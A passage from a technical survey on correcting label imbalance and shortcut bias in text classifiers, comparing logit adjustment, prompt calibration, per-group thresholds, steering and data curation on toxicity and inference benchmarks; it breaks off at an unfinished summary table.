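training probability of a label = (examples with the label × e^logit) / (sum of the same quantity over all labels)

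If the classifier gives a toxic comment equal logits for both labels, the training probability of "toxic" is 0.05, so the loss is 3.0 instead of 0.69. The classifier has to raise the "toxic" logit 2.9 above the other one to bring that probability to 0.5. A harmless comment with equal logits has a loss of 0.05, so favouring the common label can reduce its loss very little.

Menon and colleagues tested both forms of the correction on four image datasets and measured the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates. On photographs of plant and animal species, the balanced error fell from 38.7% to 34.0% with the correction after training and to 33.6% with the correction in the loss. The loss version did slightly better on all four datasets, but the version applied after training takes almost no effort to try on an existing classifier.

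A developer should choose one of the two, because applying both removes the class frequencies twice. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined balanced softmax with sampling that draws every class equally often. In a limiting case they analyse, a class's weight becomes inversely proportional to the square of its size. If one class had 19 times as many examples as another, each example of the smaller class would then count 361 times as much as one from the larger class, instead of 19 times.

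### More toxic comments caught, more false alarms

Suppose 5% of a platform's comments are toxic, as in the training data. The table shows what happens to 10,000 comments if the classifier's scores follow two bell curves, one for toxic comments and one for harmless ones, with means two standard deviations apart. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones.

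| Adjustment | Toxic comments caught, of 500 | Harmless comments flagged, of 9,500 | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 159 | 64 | 71% | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| Half (τ = 0.5) | 302 | 392 | 44% | 94.1% | 78.1% |
| Full (τ = 1) | 421 | 1,507 | 22% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Without adjustment, the classifier flags 223 comments when 500 are toxic, which is the unavoidable kind of amplification described earlier. With full adjustment, it flags 1,928, so it overpredicts the rare toxic label by more than it underpredicted it before.

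Balanced accuracy and overall accuracy diverge because they weight errors differently. Balanced accuracy gives the 500 toxic comments as much total weight as the 9,500 harmless ones, so one missed toxic comment counts as much as 19 false alarms. Overall accuracy weights every error equally. Neither ratio is based on what the platform loses from each kind of mistake. If moderators read every flagged comment, 1,507 false alarms may be tolerable, but they probably aren't if the platform deletes flagged comments automatically. The half adjustment falls between the two ratios, counting one missed toxic comment as much as about 4.4 false alarms.

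*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) and *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) both describe replacing the class frequencies rather than removing them. The developer subtracts the log of each label's share in training and adds the log of its expected share in use. On a site where 20% of comments are toxic, the comment from the first example would get a probability of 0.67. The formula also corrects classifiers trained on artificially balanced data, which overestimate rare labels. If 5% of real comments are toxic, a probability of 0.89 from such a classifier becomes 0.30.

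Tests on text show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In *AutoTail-BSFGM*, Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026) sorted Chinese research papers by field. They combined a weak form of balanced softmax with an extra correction for the rarest labels and with training against small disturbances of the word embeddings. With only titles as input, balanced accuracy rose by 1.22 points on data reserved for a final test, while overall accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of balanced softmax from that of the other two changes. Xiang and colleagues kept balanced softmax weak because a full correction could help on one part of the data and hurt on another.

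Logit adjustment may also be a poor choice for rare classes compared with other methods. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for identifying cell types. With logit adjustment, the model found more cells of the rare types, but the labels it gave for those types were wrong more often than with any other loss. Weighting the classes, or requiring a wider margin for rare ones, helped the model find more rare cells and also made its labels for them more accurate. Those losses may have changed what the model learned, whereas moving the cut-off does not help it distinguish the classes.

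### Overconfidence, long training and shortcuts

Logit adjustment works well only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the comments given a probability of 0.30 are toxic. Neural networks are often overconfident, and if one gives a comment 0.001 when it should give 0.05, removing the effect of class frequencies raises the probability to 0.02 instead of 0.5. Menon and colleagues therefore treat τ as a setting to tune. On one image dataset, the best possible value lowered the balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1%.

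*Prior2Posterior* (2024) divides by the model's average prediction for each class instead of the class's share of the data. This improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in twelve comparisons on images.

An offset inside the loss can lose its effect when training runs very long. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers trained long after they fit every example. The logits keep growing, and an offset of 2.9 hardly matters once they differ by 50. Fixed class weights also lose their effect. Multiplying the logits by a different constant for each class still works at that stage but can harm rare classes early in training, so Kini and colleagues use it together with offsets.

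Shortcuts are a more basic problem. The derivation assumes that texts with a given label look the same in training and in use, and that only the frequency of the labels may change. Ren and colleagues state this assumption, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) examines it. It fails if harmless comments about a religion were rare in the training data but are common on the platform.

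Adding the same offset for every text also does not remove the effect of a shortcut. Suppose that naming a religion raises the "toxic" logit by 1.5. A harmless comment gets a toxicity probability of 0.02 without the name and 0.08 with it, so the classifier lets both versions through. After the developer corrects for the toxic class's 5% frequency, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.63, and the classifier flags the comment only if it names the religion.

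Logit adjustment can therefore help the worst group if the classifier mostly misses toxic comments about that group, but hurt it if the classifier already flags too many harmless ones, as with the Civil Comments classifier that did worst on non-toxic comments mentioning Black identity. Kini and colleagues offer a version with separate constants for each combination of class and group. It can target errors concentrated in one group, but it needs group labels for the training data.

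### Calibrating a prompted model

A prompted model's label bias comes from pretraining and the prompt, so the developer has no class frequencies to subtract. Calibration methods instead measure the bias and then subtract it in much the same way.

Tony Zhao, Eric Wallace and others introduced contextual calibration in 2021. It estimates a model's bias toward each label by replacing the text to be classified with something empty of content, such as "N/A", and keeping the rest of the prompt. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.73 and "negative" 0.27 for "N/A", and 0.60 and 0.40 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.82 and 1.48, which rescale to 0.36 and 0.64, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

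Batch calibration, which Han Zhou and others proposed in 2023, instead uses the average over a batch of real, unlabelled texts. For two labels, Guo and Yuan take each text's separation, which is the difference between the two labels' logits, and subtract the batch's average separation. If four reviews have separations of 3.2, 2.9, 1.1 and 0.8, the model classifies all four as positive. Subtracting the average of 2.0 leaves 1.2, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.2, so the last two reviews become negative.

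Guo and Yuan applied several methods to prompts with eight examples. In 45 of 86 cases, the model had collapsed onto one label. With two labels, a case counts as repaired if neither label gets 80% or more of the answers.

| Method | What it subtracts | Repaired, two labels | Repaired, four labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual calibration | Scores for inputs without content | 16 of 45 | 49 of 894 |
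| Pointwise mutual information | Scores for the same text without examples | 4 of 45 | – |
| Batch calibration | Average scores over the test texts | 45 of 45 | 824 of 894 |
| Normalised calibration | Whole-label scores for inputs without content | 0 of 15 | – |

Contextual calibration can remove only the bias that appears when the text is empty. Among severe two-label collapses, it worked in none of the 18 cases where the bias on empty inputs was less than 55% of the average separation on real texts. When the figure was 80% or more, it worked in four cases out of five. The correction can also stop working as more examples are added to the prompt. One diffusion model stayed balanced between "positive" and "negative" with up to 16 examples but had collapsed again by 24.

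Batch calibration looks far better, but in nine of the 45 cases rebalancing the answers did not restore accuracy, because the scores no longer contained any usable information about the text. Guo and Yuan also used test sets with equal numbers of each class, which suits the method. Suppose a model without label bias scores ten comments, of which only one is toxic. The nine harmless comments have separations of −4, −3.5, −3, −3, −3, −2.5, −2, −2 and −1, and the toxic one has 3. All ten answers are right, but the average is −2.1, and after subtracting it the model also flags three harmless comments. For rare labels, a developer would need to move the cut-off to match the expected share of each class.

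Other 2026 tests were less favourable to batch calibration. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two models decide whether short stretches of system logs showed a fault. Half of the stretches did. Across 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, they counted those in which the model reported a fault in less than 15% or more than 85% of stretches. The count was 11 without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. A few extreme scores may explain the lopsided results under batch calibration. The method subtracts the average score, and extreme scores can pull that average so far that nearly all the other texts end up on one side of the cut-off. Patel and colleagues don't report the distributions of scores, however.

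Changing the prompt worked better than either correction. When each prompt included the three most similar past incidents with their labels, none of the eight combinations was lopsided, but adding contextual calibration made two of them lopsided. Part of this success could come from past incidents that nearly duplicate the one being classified, since their labels would reveal the answer.

Labels with several tokens need another step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense first take the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities, then divide it by the label's geometric mean for inputs without content. In the earlier example, "Business & Finance" had a geometric mean of 0.45 and "Health" had 0.10. If their geometric means for empty inputs were 0.50 and 0.05, the calibrated scores would be 0.9 and 2.0, and the classifier would choose "Health".

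The order matters because contextual calibration without length correction can severely reduce performance. When the input is empty, the product of probabilities for a long label is tiny, so dividing by it causes that label to be chosen almost every time. With this method, Llama 3.1's average F1 over the eight datasets mentioned earlier fell from 54.2 to 15.4. Normalised calibration raised the score, and also helped a 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

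Normalised calibration lowered F1 on the two datasets with few labels, from 83.8 to 78.0 for news topics and from 42.3 to 38.2 for five grades of sentiment. The five examples in the prompt could cover all the labels in these datasets, which probably left less bias to correct. The method also repaired none of the collapsed cases on which Guo and Yuan tried it. A developer should therefore check any calibration method on a few hundred labelled texts before using it.

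### Subtracting the prediction from the biased part alone

Counterfactual inference extends this idea to individual texts. Qian and colleagues proposed it for trained text classifiers in a 2021 paper, *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*. The classifier trains in the standard way and learns the biases of its data. For each new text, it then makes two extra predictions, one with every word masked and one with the main content words masked. The fully masked text reveals a general preference for a label, much like the empty input in contextual calibration. The partly masked text reveals what the classifier would conclude from the remaining words alone. The final score subtracts both:

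final score = score(full text) − a × score(all words masked) − b × score(content words masked)

Suppose a review praises a film but names an actor whom the classifier associates with bad reviews. A score above zero means "positive". The full review scores −0.4, the fully masked version −0.3, and the version that leaves the actor's name visible −1.0. The method subtracts a times the fully masked score and b times the partly masked score from the full review's score. If a and b are both 0.5, the result is −0.4 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.25, and the classifier labels the review positive. The partly masked score already contains the classifier's general preference, so subtracting both scores in full could overcorrect. Qian and colleagues tune a and b on validation data.

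This method works like a product of experts applied after training, with the classifier as its own bias-only model. It avoids retraining, but it takes three predictions per text and depends on masking the right words. If "not" stays visible in a natural language inference example, the method subtracts real evidence along with the shortcut. The subtraction also assumes that the effects of the biased words and the content are additive, which fails when one word changes the meaning of another. If the validation data have the same skew as the training data, tuning on them may select values of a and b that leave the shortcut in place.

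### Separate thresholds for each group

The invented surgeon classifier from the first section recognised 80% of the male surgeons and 50% of the female ones. The direct way to close this gap is to use a different threshold for each gender. Closing it gives both genders the same true positive rate, which is called equal opportunity, and a developer can do this in several ways. The table assumes that the scores follow a bell curve within each gender and occupation.

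| Thresholds | Male surgeons found, of 80 | Female surgeons found, of 20 | Others labelled surgeons | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64 | 10 | 33 | 94.1% |
| Lower for women | 64 | 16 | 84 | 89.6% |
| Higher for men | 40 | 10 | 15 | 93.5% |

Both changes reduce the true positive rate gap to zero. Lowering the threshold for women finds six more female surgeons but also mislabels 51 more women as surgeons. Raising the threshold for men misses 24 more male surgeons and finds no more female ones. Reaching equality by making one group worse off is called levelling down, and here it reduces accuracy much less than lowering the threshold for women does. A program that searched for the most accurate way to equalize the rates would therefore choose something close to the last row. Developers can detect levelling down by reporting each group's true positive rate before and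 after the change, along with the gap.

Equal true positive rates also leave false positive rates unequal. With the lower threshold, the classifier wrongly labels about 13% of women and 5% of men in other occupations as surgeons.

Applying the right threshold requires knowing the group of every person the classifier assesses. Biographies often reveal gender through pronouns, but a developer would usually have to guess religion or ethnicity, and a wrong guess could subject a person to the wrong threshold. Kini and colleagues' loss and Group DRO need group labels only during training.

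The law may rule out separate thresholds even when the group is known. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a court could treat a résumé score as such a test. In the European Union, judging applicants by different standards according to sex or ethnic origin may be direct discrimination, which the law permits only in narrow circumstances. Article 4a of the AI Act doesn't solve this, because it allows sensitive data to be used for correcting bias, while a threshold based on ethnicity would need new data on every applicant long after that correction.

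Content moderation is probably easier, since a threshold can depend on the identity a comment mentions instead of its author's identity. A platform could still level down by equalising false alarm rates through removing more harmless comments about everyone else.

### Steering one prediction at a time

A newer method determines for each text whether to make a correction, and doesn't require the shortcut or the group to be known. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, applied it to hospital discharge summaries. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient had one of 16 diseases, and changed only the word that gave the patient's gender. Gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the model's answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

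The method reads the model's internal layers but changes only the logits of the answer words. The model's final output step can turn the representation at any layer into logits, which gives a provisional preference for "Yes" or "No" at that point. The method compares an early layer, where the model first starts to commit to an answer, with the last one:

1. If both layers prefer the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a threshold, it pushes the output towards that answer.
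2. If both prefer "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
3. In all other cases, it leaves the answer unchanged.

The size of the shift depends on the early layer's preference. If "Yes" leads by 1.0 at the early layer and by 0.9 at the last, the standard setting shifts the final difference by 1.0 towards "No", to −0.1, and the answer changes to "No".

| Method | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Net gain in answers |
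| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory-guided steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Prompt asking for objectivity | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |

Shifting every answer by the same constant did more harm than good at every strength and in both directions. Two methods that do alter the model's internal activations had paired training texts to learn from, but their net gains were only 3 and 19 answers on a subset where trajectory-guided steering gained 146.

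Across all diseases, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. The method corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender but only 4.9% of those that occurred with either gender, so it seems to act on the shortcut. Most of the inconsistency remained, however, and for two diseases it rose by more than three percentage points. For five of the 16 diseases, the method introduced more errors than it corrected.

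Some of the corrections may be less useful than they appear. The prompt also allowed the answer "Questionable", but the evaluation left out the notes for which "Questionable" was correct. Part of the gain could therefore come from changing "Questionable" answers to definite ones, which a doctor might not want when the evidence is weak.

The method had a net gain with two other models and on three other medical and biomedical datasets. In notes about drug use, the share of answers that changed when mentions of alcohol and smoking were removed fell from 31.7% to 16.8%. But the correction strength that worked best for the 16 diseases did slightly more harm than good on those notes, so a developer needs labelled examples to tune it. The method also needs access to a model's internal layers, which many commercial services don't provide. All the models tested had seven or eight billion parameters.

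## Data curation and training-time methods compared on the same tasks

The results so far come from separate studies whose baselines differ too much for a direct comparison. After standard training on MNLI, BERT scored 63.3% on HANS in Guo and colleagues' experiments but only 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's. A model that gains twelve points in one study can therefore still be less accurate than a model that gains six in another. Studies that test several remedies on one model and one dataset avoid this problem.

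### Swear words, identity terms and dialect

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early comparison, used 86,000 tweets that Founta and others collected in 2018. Annotators who saw the text but not the author or the conversation had labeled 32,000 of them abusive or hateful. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model on the full dataset and on several subsets, each a third of the data, selected by AFLite or taken from the easy, ambiguous and hard regions of dataset cartography. For debiased training, they used a product of experts in which the main model learns how much weight to give a bias-only model. The bias-only model's input was either a count of trigger words (slurs, swear words and identity terms) or an estimate of the tweet's dialect.

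The three middle columns of the table give the share of harmless tweets that each classifier flagged as toxic. The last column comes from 12,000 other tweets whose authors had reported their race. It gives the share of Black authors' tweets that the classifier flagged, divided by the same share for White authors.

| Training | Accuracy | Neutral identity terms | Swear words | AAVE | Black/White ratio |
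| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, all data | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Product of experts, trigger words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Product of experts, dialect | – | – | – | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 1.60 |
| AFLite third | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% | 1.59 |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3% | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% | 1.80 |
| Hard third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 1.84 |
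| Easy third | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 1.94 |
| All data, some AAVE tweets relabelled | – | – | – | 12.7% | 1.53 |

Debiased training cut the rate of false alarms on swearing by 20 points, but it also lowered accuracy by almost four points because swearing is real evidence of toxicity in these data. Filtering the data preserved accuracy and helped with identity terms, but every model trained on filtered data still flagged at least 60% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words.

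A weaker correlation between swear words and the toxic label did not reliably produce a less biased classifier. The correlation was 0.67 in the full data. In the hard third it was 0.58, and false alarms on swearing fell slightly. In the easy third it rose to 0.77, but false alarms fell further.

Dialect bias persisted under both approaches. Training on the hard third reduced false alarms on AAVE by three points, the most of any filter, but it widened the relative gap between Black and White authors because the flagging rate, which fell for both groups, fell by a larger proportion for White authors. The ratio of the two rates measures bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The sample was also small, since only 374 of the 4,132 authors were African American. If each author contributed a similar number of tweets, about 1,100 would be by Black authors, too few to distinguish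 most of the methods.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the labels instead. They had GPT-3 rewrite AAVE tweets in White-aligned English, and they relabelled a toxic AAVE tweet as harmless if a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAVE tweets. The classifier trained on the new labels had the fewest false alarms on AAVE and the lowest ratio, although F1 on the original labels fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Part of that fall may come from correct predictions being scored as errors, since the test labels have the same dialect bias.

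The researchers agreed with 84% of the new labels in a sample of 50, but they warn against using the method in practice because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and can add toxic language. They recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

The choice of annotators also affects larger models. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B judged toxicity with 64.3% accuracy before fine-tuning, 72.3% after training on labels from people outside the targeted group, and 74.9% after training on aggregated labels.

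### From a list of suspicions to tested shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues had to write the word lists and choose the dialects themselves. UNMASK, the pipeline that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates this work in four steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o receives 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false. One such program checks whether more than half the words of the shorter sentence also appear in the other.
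2. **Filter.** The pipeline repairs faulty programs, merges duplicates and looks for patterns that predict a label. A pattern must raise the odds of its label at least 1.5 times in 70% of the examples and again in the remaining 30%.
3. **Test the classifier.** GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second model checks that label without knowing which one to expect. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by at least three points on average and the fall is statistically significant.
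4. **Form groups.** The surviving programs sort the training examples by label and by whether the pattern is present. The pipeline then draws equal numbers from each group.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the filter selected ten, including negation. About 53% of hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions, compared with 28% of the others, so the odds of contradiction were 2.86 times as high with negation. Removing negation words lowered the probability BERT gave to contradiction by 7.9 points. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. A full run cost under $10 in model fees.

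Neither BERT nor RoBERTa appeared to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio, a word like "always" in the premise combined with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. But they tested only 27 edited pairs, and BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation, so a larger sample could have reversed the result.

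On Civil Comments, six of the ten selected patterns contained identity terms, which together covered every marked identity except male and female. The others included frequent use of "you" and insults such as "idiot". Both classifiers depended on all ten patterns, most strongly on the insults. Removing the insults lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. The test therefore selects legitimate evidence as well as shortcuts. Many edits also removed several patterns at once, which inflates the measured effect of each.

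As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pipeline on two sets of film reviews. The filter again found ten patterns in each, all lists of words such as "superb" and "awful". BERT depended on none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test, and its probabilities changed by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that these words express the sentiment itself. An edited review also has to keep its sentiment, so it still contains other praise or criticism for BERT to use. A comment without its insult may offer much less evidence of toxicity, which could explain why BERT did depend on insults in the same test.

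Debiasing the longer of the two review sets had no clear benefit. Retraining the last layer changed accuracy from 92.1% to 91.9%, while concept erasure lowered accuracy to 72.2% because it removed the sentiment along with the words.

### The best method depends on the task

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the surviving patterns to debias both classifiers. The weighted product of experts in the table also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Embedding regularisation, from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), discourages the embeddings from encoding the shortcut. On MNLI, embedding regularisation used a fixed negation marker. Just Train Twice used no group labels.

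| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Civil Comments worst group, BERT | Civil Comments worst group, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 51.3% | 75.1% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
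| Embedding regularisation | 59.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Concept erasure (LEACE) | 57.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 72.5% | – | – |

The weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points. Last-layer retraining, tested on HANS in a version with a different penalty on large weights, did not help. On Civil Comments, last-layer retraining was the best method for both classifiers. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%.

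Even the debiased BERT with the best result on HANS still often used the word-overlap shortcut. Where the overlap rule fails, the model was right on 55% of pairs with simple word overlap, 35% of pairs where the hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise, and only 19% of pairs where it is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The 55% figure varied by more than 18 points between runs.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the form of the shortcuts. In MNLI, the shortcuts are patterns across a pair of sentences that point to three different labels, and a new last layer may be too simple to separate them from the real evidence. In Civil Comments, they are mostly identity terms that point to one label, and the network already distinguishes toxic from harmless comments well.

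The effect of last-layer retraining may depend as much on the set-up as on the task. The method clearly helped BERT's worst group on MNLI when Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it, but it lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9% in Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced held-out examples by negation alone, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava balanced nine patterns at once, using training examples the network had already fitted. With a penalty closer to the original recipe, BERT's ordinary MNLI accuracy ranged from 52% to 80% across three runs. The drop in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence against last-layer retraining for inference tasks in general.

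Which patterns work better also depends on the training method. With last-layer retraining on Civil Comments, groups built from simple word statistics gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, seven points lower than groups built from UNMASK's patterns, because the ten highest-ranked words were all insults. With a product of experts, the simple word list gave a higher worst-group accuracy than UNMASK's patterns, 69.3% compared with 66.0%. For all eight identities, the product of experts was more accurate on harmless comments with UNMASK's patterns than with the simpler lists, but less accurate on toxic ones. Its average accuracy over the 16 groups with UNMASK's patterns was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for standard training, so the method had mostly moved errors from one set of groups to another.

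Using a language model to name shortcuts can also fail. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) examined methods in which the language model proposes shortcuts from the class names alone. On pictures of cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, these methods did worse than a linear classifier with no debiasing. They still did worse when given the true shortcuts, so finding the names was only part of the problem.

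### RoBERTa's better grammar and worse start on toxicity

Without debiasing, RoBERTa was 22 points more accurate than BERT on HANS but 3.3 points less accurate on the worst group in Civil Comments. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining helps a model rely less on word overlap but does not stop it from associating identity with toxicity, and may strengthen that association.

The difference makes sense because the two shortcuts fail for different reasons. A classifier needs grammar to avoid relying on word overlap, and it can learn grammar from ordinary text. But knowing grammar does not help it recognize that a mention of a religion is harmless. Web text can also associate identity terms with hostility, as Steed and colleagues suspected for the word "gay".

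RoBERTa still uses word overlap. Removing the overlap patterns clearly lowered the probability it assigned to entailment too, and it was right on only 30% of the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise but does not follow from it. Its advantage is largest when the premise and hypothesis use the same words in different roles.

### Simple balancing against Group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues tuned each method by trying 50 random settings and running each setting five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy for BERT. The training times are medians across these two datasets and two sets of photographs.

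| Method | Group labels for training | MNLI | Civil Comments | Minutes per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | No | 67.6% | 61.3% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74 |
| Undersampling to equal label counts | No | 64.9% | 51.2% | 19 |
| Sampling each label equally often | No | 68.0% | 67.5% | 39 |
| Sampling each group equally often | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% | 33 |
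| Undersampling to equal group sizes | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% | 39 |

On Civil Comments, sampling each label equally often did as well as Just Train Twice in about half the time. This supports the suspicion that much of the gain from Just Train Twice on this dataset comes from correcting the class imbalance. Undersampling the labels did worse than standard training, perhaps because it discarded many examples from the rarest groups by chance.

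Group DRO's lead on MNLI is the main exception to the finding that balancing is enough. About 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, and 76% of these are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. To correct this shortcut, undersampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, or 4% of the data, compared with 19% on Civil Comments. Group DRO keeps all the pairs and raises a group's weight only while its loss is high.

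Artificial benchmarks can hide this difference. Kuang and colleagues prove that the presence and the absence of a feature can both strongly predict a label only if the feature is about as common as the label. Benchmark designers usually make the two about equally common, so nearly every example contains the shortcut. Negation, however, is much rarer than contradiction, so its absence predicts the label only weakly, and a classifier can still learn something useful from most pairs.

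All the methods in the table used group labels to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, each method's worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over the four datasets. Undersampling by group had the smallest drop and was the only method that remained nearly as good without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, so it is a sensible first method to try for a developer with group labels and little computing power.

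The worst-group figures for Civil Comments depend on how a study defines the groups. Idrissi and colleagues trained Group DRO with four groups, one for each combination of the toxicity label and whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* used the same four groups for testing as well. UNMASK's tests used 16 groups. Merging these can hide a group on which a classifier does badly.

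### Editing the data and changing the loss together

Curation and training-time debiasing can also be combined. Guo and colleagues tested PDD, their rewriting method, with and without a product of experts.

| BERT trained on MNLI | Ordinary accuracy | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 84.1% | 63.3% |
| Rewritten data | 84.8% | 69.0% |
| Product of experts | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Both | 83.1% | 72.9% |

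Each method alone gained between five and six points on HANS, and together they gained 9.6, so their effects overlapped little. The rewritten data also recovered more than half of the ordinary accuracy that the product of experts had lost. One likely reason is that the shortcut alone could solve fewer examples, so the product of experts discounted less of the data.

Combining methods is probably less useful when one of them handles a shortcut much better than the others. On PAWS, which tests models on similarly worded questions, BERT scored 42.3% with rewriting, while Guo and colleagues list 56.5% for a product of experts from an earlier study. The product of experts lowered ordinary accuracy to 86.9%, compared with 89.4% for rewriting.

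### How far the results carry over to larger models

Most of these comparisons used BERT or RoBERTa, and debiasing helps less on HANS as the encoder improves. Rewriting the data gained 5.7 points with BERT, 3.8 with RoBERTa-base, 2.8 with RoBERTa-large and 1.4 with the largest ALBERT model. The weighted product of experts gained 12.6 points with BERT and 4.1 with RoBERTa. The stronger models score higher on HANS before debiasing but still make errors on it, so better pretraining reduces the need for debiasing but doesn't eliminate it.

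On Civil Comments, by contrast, last-layer retraining gained 16.5 points with RoBERTa and 12.9 with BERT. A stronger model does not necessarily have less identity bias.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger pretrained models often had better worst-group accuracy if the classes were suitably balanced in training. With imbalanced data or the wrong kind of balancing, a larger model could do worse.

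Fine-tuned chat models learn these shortcuts too. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Civil Comments, MNLI, fact verification and duplicate questions. Every combination showed an accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups. Their remedy splits the change that fine-tuning made to each table of weights into components, ordered by size, and discards the smaller ones:

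new weights = original weights + largest components of (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

Keeping 5% to 20% of the components reduced the gap by 23% to 68% across the twelve combinations and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Keeping random components, or only the smallest, worked less well. The largest reduction, 68%, is about threefold, but the paper's abstract reports reductions of up to fivefold.

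The method needs no retraining, but Sun and Troitskii chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap on data with group labels. Some of the benefit may come from undoing the fine-tuning. In a control experiment, a marker appeared in every negative training review and no positive one. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on a test in which the marker did not predict the label. Discarding 95% of the components raised accuracy to 87%, close to the model's 88% before fine-tuning.

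Prompted models are used without retraining, but they still make different errors for different groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) filled 421 sentence templates with each of seven groups and asked current models to detect hate speech. The models showed the same pattern of identity-specific errors that researchers found in fine-tuned classifiers in 2021. Differences in false alarms largely disappeared when the sentences were otherwise identical. The remaining differences came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt could introduce a new bias. One model detected less hate speech against immigrants when the definition left them out.

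Reasoning and few-shot examples do not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) compared fine-tuned, prompted and reasoning models on toxicity classification. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the model and the group the text was about. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model had the highest overall accuracy, at 79%.

The largest model fine-tuned in these comparisons has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading current models. Classifiers can keep using identity terms even as they get better at grammar, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to larger models. The rankings of methods are less likely to hold, since they already changed between tasks and between set-ups on the same encoder.

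### Methods by stage

The table compares the main remedies by what a developer needs before using them. "Group labels" means labels on individual examples, and most of the training methods also need some of these labels for choosing settings.

| Stage and method | Needed in advance | Cost | What it fixes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
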